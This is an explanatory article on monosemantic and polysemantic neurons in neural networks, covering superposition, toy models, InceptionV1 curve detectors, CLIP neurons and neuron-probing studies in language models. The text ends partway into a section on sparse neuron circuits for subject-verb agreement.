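# Monosemantic neurons: when single neurons track one interpretable feature

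## What a monosemantic neuron is and why superposition makes it rare

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers inside a layer are its activations. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to each sum separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one coordinate of the activations just after that function. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the neurons are in the MLP layers, which process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately.

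A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually one that a person can name, such as a curve at a certain angle or text in French. A monosemantic neuron activates for only one feature. The standard example is the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites them as neurons that clearly correspond to features. A polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated features. For example, one neuron near the output of the image classifier ResNet50 activates strongly for both lipstick and wild boars (Dreyer and colleagues, cited in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, 2026).

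The difference matters to anyone trying to work out how a network reaches its outputs. If every neuron were monosemantic, one could label the neurons and read the weights between them as connections between known features. Polysemantic neurons make this much harder. When two connected neurons carry five features each, the single weight between them governs 25 possible connections between features, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety. Elhage and colleagues write that neurons corresponding to clean features seem to be rare in large language models.

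### When several cases count as one feature

Whether a neuron tracks one feature or several depends on how broadly we define the feature. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied an image classifier whose output layer has one neuron per category. They sorted each category's roughly 1,300 training images into ten clusters of similar images, then generated a synthetic image for each cluster that activates the category's neuron. For the grocery store neuron, some of these images show the storefront from the parking lot and others show rows of produce inside. The two kinds of image look almost nothing alike, but both show a grocery store, so the neuron still has a single meaning. Nguyen and colleagues called such neurons multifaceted.

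*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes the same distinction. A neuron for cutlery that activates for knives, forks and spoons is "faceted", while one that activates for dice and poetry is polysemantic. The paper calls the distinction subjective for now, because nobody has formally defined when two things share a meaning. But a proposed shared meaning can be partly checked. As AISafety.info points out, if a neuron that activates for cats and cars is really tracking sleekness, it should also activate for snakes and ferrets.

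A neuron can also seem to track several features when it tracks only one. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises the case of words with more than one sense. A neuron that activates for both river banks and banks that lend money seems to mix two concepts, but it may only be tracking the word "bank". Other neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may track a real property that people haven't named yet. Elhage and colleagues therefore use a definition that doesn't depend on human vocabulary: a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They concede that this is slightly circular. The definition also relies on monosemantic neurons to establish what counts as a feature, which is awkward when the question is how many neurons are monosemantic.

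### Why features might line up with neurons

The individual numbers inside a network generally have no reason to mean anything on their own. For example, a language model represents each input token as a list of numbers called a word embedding. If only linear operations surround the embeddings, one can multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and multiply the next layer's weights by the inverse of M to compensate. Every coordinate changes but the output stays the same, so no coordinate is special.

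A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. ReLU, for example, turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The function therefore makes the axes it acts on different from all other directions. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. In a transformer, the MLP layers have a privileged basis, but the token embeddings do not, and neither does the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

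A privileged basis makes features more likely to lie along the axes, because a neuron can then pass on one feature, or cut it off below a threshold, without affecting the others. It doesn't guarantee this alignment, however, and many features evidently don't lie along the axes.

### The superposition argument

The leading explanation for why monosemantic neurons are rare is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Texts have an extremely large number of properties worth knowing. For example, language models have information about people with only a modest public presence, including, as Elhage and colleagues note, several of themselves. If each such feature needed its own neuron, the network would have to leave most of them out.

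Suppose each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and the layer represents an input by adding up the directions of the features present in it. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions it can hold at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in a layer of 4,096 neurons typically have a cosine of about 1/64, which puts them within about one degree of a right angle.

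Superposition causes interference between features. To read off one feature, a later layer measures how far the activations extend along that feature's direction, and every other active feature adds a little to the measurement. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 20 other features of equal strength add noise of about 0.07 to a signal of 1, and a thousand add about 0.5. Interference therefore depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many the layer stores. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can hold exponentially many features that a linear readout can recover, as long as few are active on any one input. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), for one fixed linear readout, the number of neurons must grow almost with the square of the number of features active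 together, but only with the logarithm of the number stored.

Most features are rare. Few sentences mention any given person, and few patches of an image contain a dog's head. Suppose there are five independent features, each present with probability p. When one of them is present, the chance that at least one of the other four is also present is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. This is 94% at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.1, and 3.9% at p = 0.01. Features with overlapping directions therefore interfere with each other much less often when they are rare.

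Even a feature that is present by itself produces a nonzero reading along its neighbours' directions, so superposition relies on a nonlinear function as well as on rarity. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which a single number stores two features, each either absent (0) or present (1). The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. Applying ReLU to the number recovers the first feature, and applying ReLU to its negative recovers the second. Both readings are wrong when both features are present, because they cancel to zero. If each feature is independently present with probability p, this happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². Reserving the number for one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01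 without it. A purely linear readout of the same number explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

### Neurons in a trained toy network

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements, using networks small enough to inspect completely. In their synthetic inputs, each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network must compress these values into a smaller hidden layer and reproduce them at the output. Features differ in importance, meaning how heavily errors on them count in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all were always present. When each feature was present 20% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite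 directions. At 10%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

That first model has no privileged basis, so it has no neurons in the strict sense. A second version adds a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, x′ the reconstruction, W a matrix of learned weights and b a list of learned offsets. W connects features directly to neurons, so it shows how many features each neuron carries. Elhage and colleagues used ten features and five neurons, and made each feature three quarters as important as the one before it. For each setting, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

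| Probability that a feature is present | Monosemantic neurons | Contents of the remaining neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | none remaining |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 features in 2 neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 features in 3 neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 features in 4 neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 features in 5 neurons |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | each feature on a pair of neurons |

As features become rarer, the network stores more of them and has fewer monosemantic neurons. The most important features are the last to lose their dedicated neurons, because interference with them raises the loss most. In the last row, all ten possible pairs of the five neurons are in use.

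Elhage and colleagues note that this model's task is only to copy the input, so the hidden ReLU just gets in the way, and slightly larger versions learn to bypass it. They therefore trained another network to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons, which does require the ReLU. As before, neurons became more polysemantic as features became rarer. With features present 30% of the time, every neuron was monosemantic. At 3%, a few highly polysemantic neurons carried the less important features, and at 0.1%, all neurons were highly polysemantic. At intermediate settings, many neurons combined one feature at a large weight with others at small weights, so they would look monosemantic to anyone who examined only their strongest activations.

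*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) used a different toy model and found broadly the same pattern: important features get their own dimensions, unimportant ones are not represented, and those in between share dimensions. This agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one particular set-up. It may still not hold in networks of ordinary size, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

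If superposition is common in practice, most features are directions that don't align with any single neuron. Researchers have built tools to look for these directions, including sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network trained to reproduce what an MLP layer computes.

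### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Researchers have observed that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate for unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, but it is a hypothesis about how networks store features. Polysemanticity does not imply superposition, because rotating two perfectly separate features away from the neuron axes is enough to make neurons polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

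Some polysemanticity may instead be an accident of initialisation. Networks start from random weights, so by chance one neuron will be slightly more correlated with a given feature than the others are, and training strengthens that correlation. If the same neuron starts out most correlated with two unrelated features, it can end up representing both while other neurons go unused. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows this, in theory and in experiments, for networks with ample neurons for every feature. Both noise and regularisation (here, a training penalty that favours sparse activations) can cause it.

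With m neurons, the same neuron starts out ahead for two given features with probability 1/m, and n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. This gives an average of about eight collisions for 256 features and 4,096 neurons, and about 128 for 256 features and 256 neurons. Training can still move some of these pairs onto separate neurons. In this simple model, chance makes polysemantic neurons common only when there are nearly as many features as neurons, and it would not easily explain a layer in which almost every neuron is polysemantic.

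*What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents the two explanations as compatible, so both could apply to the same network. Better training might remove accidental sharing without any loss, but removing superposition from a layer of fixed width means storing fewer features. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

### Specialised neurons from ordinary training

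Ordinary training can also produce many monosemantic neurons. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) found this in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* with a regression problem, in which the network predicts one number from a list of numbers. The inputs fall into 25 well-separated clusters. Within each cluster, the number to predict depends only on the input's position along one direction, which differs from cluster to cluster. The network has a single hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and receives no cluster labels.

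Abedsoltan and colleagues call a neuron specialised if its weights lie almost entirely (a cosine of at least 0.9) in the plane of one cluster's centre and predictive direction, which randomly oriented weights almost never do. For each specialised neuron, they then measure how much of its activation energy (its mean squared activation, summed over the clusters) comes from that cluster. With ReLU, 16% of the neurons that contributed to the output were specialised, and 66% of those drew more than half their energy from their own cluster, so about one contributing neuron in ten passed both tests. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, 78% were specialised and 46% of those passed the energy test. With ReGLU, in which one weighted sum gates another, the figures were 44% and 96%, rising to 95% and 100% in a version with 50 clusters and three predictive directions in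 each. They also prove that, from small initial weights, each neuron's weights align with a single cluster early in training, but the proof doesn't cover activations, so the evidence for those comes only from the experiments.

These experiments provide limited evidence about language models. There are 4,096 neurons for 25 or 50 clusters, so there is no shortage of neurons to drive superposition. Each input belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas a word in a sentence has many properties at once. The experimenters also define the clusters, so the question of what counts as one feature never arises. A neuron that draws just over half its energy from one cluster may still activate a good deal for others. Abedsoltan and colleagues claim only that neurons can be monosemantic "at least in simple MLPs". Under the superposition account, we would expect dedicated neurons where neurons are plentiful.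 Yet about five in six of the contributing ReLU neurons in the first experiment did not specialise, even with more than 160 neurons available per cluster, so having spare neurons is not enough to make neurons monosemantic.

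## Testing whether a neuron in a vision model tracks one feature

The most closely studied candidates for monosemantic neurons are ten curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each appears to respond to curved edges at a particular angle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) outlined seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Cammarata and others in the same OpenAI group then tested the claim in detail, doing most of the manual work on one neuron, 3b:379. The study took months, though they had expected it to take a week.

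InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron at every position in an image. Each activation therefore corresponds to one patch of the image.

The team separated four claims that people often run together when they call something a curve detector:

- **Causality:** curves themselves activate the neuron, and not something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- **Generality:** the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and over a wide range of radii.
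- **Purity:** the neuron has no meaningful second function.
- **Family:** similar neurons together cover curves at all orientations.

Purity is what would make the neuron monosemantic. Causality and generality establish which feature it tracks.

### Synthetic images, photographs and hand labels

The first step was to synthesise images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible, by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise its activation. The results were always curves. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so this is evidence that curves cause the neuron to fire. Rewarding the procedure for producing varied images still yielded only curves, which makes a second, equally strong trigger unlikely. But the method shows only what activates the neuron most strongly, and the neuron could still respond weakly to something else.

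The team therefore sampled photographs from across the neuron's whole range of activations. Before ReLU, the value of 3b:379 averages about −200, and the neuron activates in only about 11% of cases. The strongest activations came from curves like those in the synthetic images. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or patches with no arcs, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle. This looks like a gradual decline in response to one feature, with no second feature causing the weaker activations.

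A photograph contains many things, and a single activation doesn't reveal which of them is responsible. Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so it could be a clock detector. To check, the team traced the activation back to the previous layer. The neuron's value before ReLU is a weighted sum of earlier activations, so multiplying each earlier activation by its weight gives the contribution of the earlier neuron that produced it. The team turned these contributions into pictures, which showed that the curves in the photographs drove the activation.

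Cammarata then labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing their activations, so that he couldn't adjust his labels to fit the hypothesis. He drew equal numbers from successive bands of activation and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The labels separated well by activation, but many images that activated the neuron were not labelled as curves or imperfect curves. The team traced these activations back and found subtle curves in many of the images. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because looking at hundreds of curves produced afterimages.

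The team suggested that the neuron was better than a person at spotting curves in these cases. That may be true, but the tracing method is biased toward showing curves. The earlier neurons that feed a curve detector mostly detect lines and simpler curves, so a picture built from their contributions will tend to contain lines and curves.

### How much weak activations should count

Most of the neuron's activations are weak, and most weak activations don't come from clear curves. Strong activations are too rare to see on a histogram of the neuron's activations. Most images labelled as curves also produce weak or no activation, because images that do so are far more common than images that activate the neuron strongly.

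For this reason, the team gave no precision-recall curve, the usual way to show what share of a detector's hits are correct and what share of real cases it finds. Suppose real curves occupy 0.1% of patches and the neuron detects all of them. If the labeller mistakenly sees curves in 1% of the 89% of patches where the neuron is inactive, the neuron will appear to find only about 10% of curves, a figure that mostly reflects labelling errors.

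The team instead weighted each activation value by both its frequency and its strength, which shows how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average activation. They did this because stronger activations have more influence on later layers, while an activation of zero adds nothing. The nonzero activations roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the strongest 5% supply about 20% of the total.

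By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the activation of 3b:379. The team considered the measure conservative, partly because some later operations keep only the largest activation in a neighbourhood. They attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that trigger the neuron by mistake. The case that the neuron tracks only curves depends heavily on that explanation, since a neuron with a substantial second function could also get 55% of its activation from curves.

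### Drawn curves and angles

Clear curves are rare in photographs, so the team also drew their own, systematically varying the angle and radius. Some simple drawings activated 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The neuron responded across a wide range of radii, and filling in or colouring the shapes made little difference. This supports generality and shows that the neuron doesn't need the objects or backgrounds that accompany curves in photographs.

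Straight edges activate the neuron a little if they lie at the right angle, so it might respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. These activated the neuron when one of the lines followed the direction of the preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The activation rose each time the team rounded the corner further.

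The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The neuron tracks curves well in ordinary images, but someone could probably design images that fool it. It also responds slightly more strongly to curves with short perpendicular lines along them, like the markings on a clock. The team had several possible explanations for this but didn't favour any of them.

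To test the family claim, the team rotated photographs and recorded all the curve detectors. As one neuron's activation fell, the next neuron's rose. The detectors missed some angles, though "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, partly filled the gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found directions that respond to curves at several of the missing angles. One double curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve directions and a double one, and the double one weakened when Gorton increased the penalty that keeps few directions active. So even in this family, some curve features have no neuron of their own, and some of the neurons that respond to them are probably polysemantic.

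### Evidence from the weights

Tests on images can always miss a rare second trigger. The weights provide different evidence because they determine everything that can activate the neuron. Olah and colleagues examined how simpler curve detectors in one layer connect to the curve detectors in the next. Each connection is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two neurons respond most strongly to similar angles, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, so the later neuron detects small pieces of curve along a larger one. When they respond most strongly to opposing angles, the weights along the curve are negative. The whole pattern rotates from one curve detector to the next. Neurons in later layers combine the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

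In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their understanding of InceptionV1's curve-detecting neurons by building a curve-detecting network by hand. They set its weights, about 50,000 in total, to follow the algorithm they had inferred from InceptionV1. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's did, across a range of angles and radii, but handled colours and textures less well.

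This is strong evidence that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but it doesn't establish that the trained neurons do nothing else. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second trigger in the weights, but they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. They concluded that any other trigger must be rare or weak.

The team also chose curve detectors partly because they are easy to study. Researchers already agreed that such networks detect edges, and curves are only a modest step beyond edges. Curves are also simple to draw, and the neurons are only a few layers from the input. The result shows that a neuron can track one feature, but gives little indication of how many other neurons would pass the same tests.

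### A neuron for cats and cars

One neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1, 4e:55, does not track one feature. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The synthetic images for this neuron contain whole cat faces with whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny metal of cars, which is evidence against a shared feature such as a resemblance between cats' eyes and headlights. Olah and colleagues concluded that the neuron responds to unrelated things.

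InceptionV1 also has a multifaceted neuron that responds to dog heads facing in any direction. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads along separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and then combines them in one neuron. The weights can therefore show that a neuron responds to separate cases, but not whether those cases count as one feature.

Olah and colleagues also found a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no comparable neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so this polysemanticity didn't arise from an inability to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues explained it as superposition, which would work here as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The example fits that account well, although they did not measure whether sharing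 neurons improves the network's performance.

### Why top examples mislead

Few neurons are studied for months, and a common shortcut is to look at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, find what they have in common, and treat that as its meaning. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be badly misleading in a language model. In questions from Quora, the top examples for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have found a convincing pattern, but which pattern depended on the dataset.

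Two annotators judged sets of ten top examples, and both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons. But they also found one for 27 of 33 random directions, compared with 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues identified three causes:

- Each dataset occupies its own region of the model's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ between datasets.
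- Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten most extreme sentences often resemble each other even if the direction itself has no consistent meaning.
- People differ in how readily they see patterns, and sometimes see ones that aren't there.

These "neurons" were coordinates of the model's final output for each sentence, not neurons in an MLP layer. Such coordinates have less reason to line up with features, so it isn't surprising that random directions looked just as meaningful. The experiment therefore leaves open whether MLP neurons are more meaningful than random directions, but it shows that a clear pattern in the top examples is weak evidence of monosemanticity, and that researchers should use several datasets and compare neurons with random directions.

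Top examples also account for very little of a neuron's effect on the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, ablated each neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 by setting its activation to zero, and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top 10% for 31%. The top 100 images matter several times more than typical ones, but they are a tiny share of the 50,000.

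A neuron's lower activations can also have a different meaning from its highest ones. One ResNet-50 neuron responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another responds to birds at every activation level, although the types of bird change. Someone who looked only at the top examples could label both neurons monosemantic, but a wider sample would support that label only for the second.

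Researchers who compare thousands of neurons need automatic measures, which have their own limitations. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found that neurons whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models become more monosemantic as models grow. This held in language models and in vision models of up to 5 billion parameters. But in the vision models they judged monosemanticity from the images that activated each neuron most strongly, so the finding may not hold for weaker activations.

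Other measures are based on whether a neuron responds to only one category in a labelled dataset. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) used 100 object categories and acknowledged that these may be too coarse to capture textures and parts. A curve detector would score poorly on such a measure because objects in almost every category have curves.

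### People and places in CLIP

Some neurons appear to track features more abstract than curves. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. One neuron in its image-processing half responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and pictures of the word "spider". Another responds to Donald Trump. The team hand-labelled about 650 images from across that neuron's activation spectrum, and over 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Images of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated the neuron more weakly, so it may track a broader topic centred on Trump.

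In a sample of 50 neurons from the same layer, Goh and colleagues classified 76% as interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), 18% as polysemantic and 6% as not yet interpretable. Their preliminary survey of the layer relied on synthetic images and top-activating examples, and closer study can change a neuron's classification. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to flags, country names and other symbols of East Africa, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seem to be mostly responses to people's ethnicity.

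Even in CLIP, many features have no dedicated neuron. Goh and colleagues note that the model represents most of the people it recognises through combinations of neurons. It can also often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but the researchers searched for a San Francisco neuron and found none, according to *multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's article announcing the work.

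## Finding monosemantic neurons in language models and estimating how common they are

Pythia 6.9B, a fairly small language model, has about 524,000 neurons. Nobody can study each of them for months, as the OpenAI team did with one curve detector, so researchers need quicker methods. Some researchers start with a concept and look for a neuron that tracks it. This is a good way to find examples, but to learn how common such neurons are, researchers have to examine neurons they didn't choose for a concept.

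### Searching by concept

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for over 100 features in seven models of the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, and facts about people such as their occupation. The search for each feature went as follows:

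1. Collect text and label where the feature is present.
2. Run the model on the text and record the neuron activations in each MLP layer.
3. Train a sparse probe on each layer, meaning a linear classifier that predicts the label from at most k neurons.
4. Reduce k to 1, which leaves the single neuron that best predicts the label.
5. Score the probe on text it wasn't trained on.
6. Inspect the neuron's activations on a wider range of text, and ablate it to see how the model's predictions change.

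Trying every set of k neurons would take far too long, so the team trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and retrained on them. They repeated this with fewer neurons each time, from 256 down to one. For small k, they could also use an algorithm that provably finds the best set.

The score is F1, which combines precision (P, the share of hits that are correct) with recall (R, the share of real cases found):

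F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A neuron with high recall and low precision responds to more than the labelled feature, either because it is polysemantic or because it tracks something broader. High precision and low recall suggest that the neuron tracks a narrower feature, such as French nouns instead of all French text. Some neurons fit no familiar category, such as one in Pythia 6.9B that activates on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles.

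The choice of negative examples also affects which neuron a probe finds. Suppose the positive examples are names of politicians. If the negatives are random words, the probe may find a neuron for people in general. If the negatives are names of other people, it may find a neuron for politics, which also activates on "The Democratic Party".

### Compound words in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their separate parts. The negative examples contained one of the two words without the other. For each compound, they found many individual neurons that almost perfectly distinguished it from the negative examples.

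On a wider range of text, however, these neurons activated for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and "International Coven", among many others. Its top 20 examples would not have shown most of this variety, because when the team searched 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

The model can still identify a compound word by combining several such neurons. The team found three neurons in one layer that activate for "social security" but mostly not for either word alone. Each also activates for other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the three share few of these phrases. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 2 for "social security" and up to 3 for its other phrases. The sum is 6 for "social security" but only about 3 for a phrase that activates only one neuron. In the real model,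 adding the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word pair the team observed.

This is direct evidence of superposition in a trained language model. Word pairs are well suited to superposition because a token can complete only one pair at a time, so these features are never active together. The team also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases. They expected this pattern from toy models of superposition, so it is indirect evidence that early layers rely on superposition more than later ones.

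### Neurons for French and Go code

Gurnee and colleagues found the best candidates for monosemantic neurons in the middle layers, where some neurons activate almost exclusively on one kind of text, such as French, code in the programming language Go, or US patent documents. They checked the activation on every token, which rules out neurons that respond only to French nouns, for example. One neuron in Pythia 1B activates on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the keyword.

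Ablation supported this interpretation. Setting such a neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting text of the relevant kind but barely changed its predictions on other text. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest. The largest model may have other neurons that carry much of the same information.

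The team suggested two reasons why a feature like this might get its own neuron. First, knowing the language of a text could be important enough to justify using a whole neuron to avoid interference. This fits the toy models, in which the most important features keep their own neurons the longest. Second, such features may not be all-or-nothing or mutually exclusive, which would make them harder to store in superposition than word pairs.

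Even so, the team emphasised that proving a neuron monosemantic is extremely difficult. One would first have to define the feature precisely. The French neuron, for example, also activates on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't activate in code comments. One would then have to check the definition against billions of tokens. A rare enough second trigger won't appear in random samples or affect averages, so the team recommended looking for strong activations in text that should contain little French.

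Failing to find a single neuron for a feature doesn't prove superposition either. A model might have no neuron for athletes because it has separate neurons for different sports. The team found neurons that seemed to track particular types of athlete, but most responded to anything related to the sport, and the one for hockey players seemed to be a neuron for Canada.

### High scores for rare features

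A high F1 score can be misleading if the test set contains far more positive examples than ordinary text. Suppose a neuron activates on 95% of tokens that have a feature and 5% of tokens that don't. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, precision and recall are both 95%, so F1 is 0.95. Now suppose that in ordinary text only one token in a thousand has the feature. In a million tokens, the neuron activates on 950 of the 1,000 tokens with the feature and 49,950 of the 999,000 without it. Only 1.9% of its activations are on tokens with the feature, and F1 falls to about 0.04.

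Gurnee and colleagues encountered this problem with a neuron for research paper titles. It had an F1 score above 0.95, but these titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section titles, so the neuron may still track one feature, titles in general. The F1 score could not have shown whether the remaining activations were related.

Probes that use a whole layer can have the opposite weakness of succeeding too easily to be informative. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, studied how a 1.5-billion-parameter code model represents Python constructs such as the "for" loop. By the first saved training checkpoint, linear probes already distinguished real uses of a construct from the same word in other roles, such as in a comment, with a median accuracy of 99.8%. This leaves almost no room to compare constructs or track later changes.

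Wilam therefore scored each neuron by subtracting its average response to the word "for" in other roles from its average response to real "for" loops, then dividing the difference by the neuron's normal variation. The 5% of neurons that scored highest for "for" loops tended to score high for many other constructs too. Where grammar fixes the next token, ablating a construct's top 5% raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than ablating random neurons, roughly equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct token by a third.

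This suggests that most neurons that respond strongly to "for" loops aren't dedicated to them, but it doesn't establish that they are polysemantic. With a fixed cut-off of 5% and 169 constructs, the average neuron is in the top group for about eight constructs, so some overlap is inevitable. A neuron that responds to many constructs might also track one broad feature, such as the start of a statement.

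### Surveys of neurons not chosen by concept

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all roughly 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. GPT-4 read text that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. For 5,203 neurons (1.7%), the predictions accounted for over half of the variance in activation.

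This figure means that short explanations described very few neurons well, at least with the methods of the time. It isn't an estimate of how many neurons are monosemantic, because GPT-4's explanations may have missed the feature that some neurons track, and a neuron with a rare second trigger could still get a high score.

Researchers at Anthropic reached a similarly negative conclusion in 2023 for a one-layer transformer. They compared its neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, and a person rated how interpretable each neuron and feature was, using examples from different intervals of its activation range. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about what it represented. The median interval of a sparse-autoencoder feature scored 12, indicating a confident and consistent interpretation.

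The same group repeated the comparison on a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). They inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features, and found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. They also had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 of each and predict their activations, and it did significantly better for the features. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most features did not simply duplicate a single neuron. However, they trained the sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many layers. Features learned from a single MLP layer might match its neurons more closely.

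Other surveys cover only one kind of feature or one part of a neuron's behaviour. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* counts neurons that respond selectively to one sense of an ambiguous word. They make up less than 1% of every layer in 12-layer models such as GPT-2 and BERT, and at most 1.8% of any layer in Pythia 1B. Probes restricted to these neurons identify the correct sense over 90% of the time, while probes on the other neurons do little better than chance. The count excludes monosemantic neurons for other kinds of features, such as a neuron for French.

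One can also look for candidates in the weights, without running any text through the model. A neuron's output weights determine which tokens it makes more or less likely. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) proposes that monosemantic neurons strongly affect a few tokens and have little effect on the rest, so the distribution of their effects has heavy tails, or high kurtosis. Among neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts, the median neuron was at the 90th percentile of kurtosis in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B, compared with random neurons from the same layers. These neurons were already known to have clear patterns in their effects on tokens, so their high kurtosis is not very surprising. The measure also leaves out the inputs that activate a neuron, which could still be unrelated to each other.

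### Small sets of causally important neurons

The surveys led many researchers to replace neurons with learned features when tracing how a model reaches an output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this isn't always necessary. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "does" than to "do".

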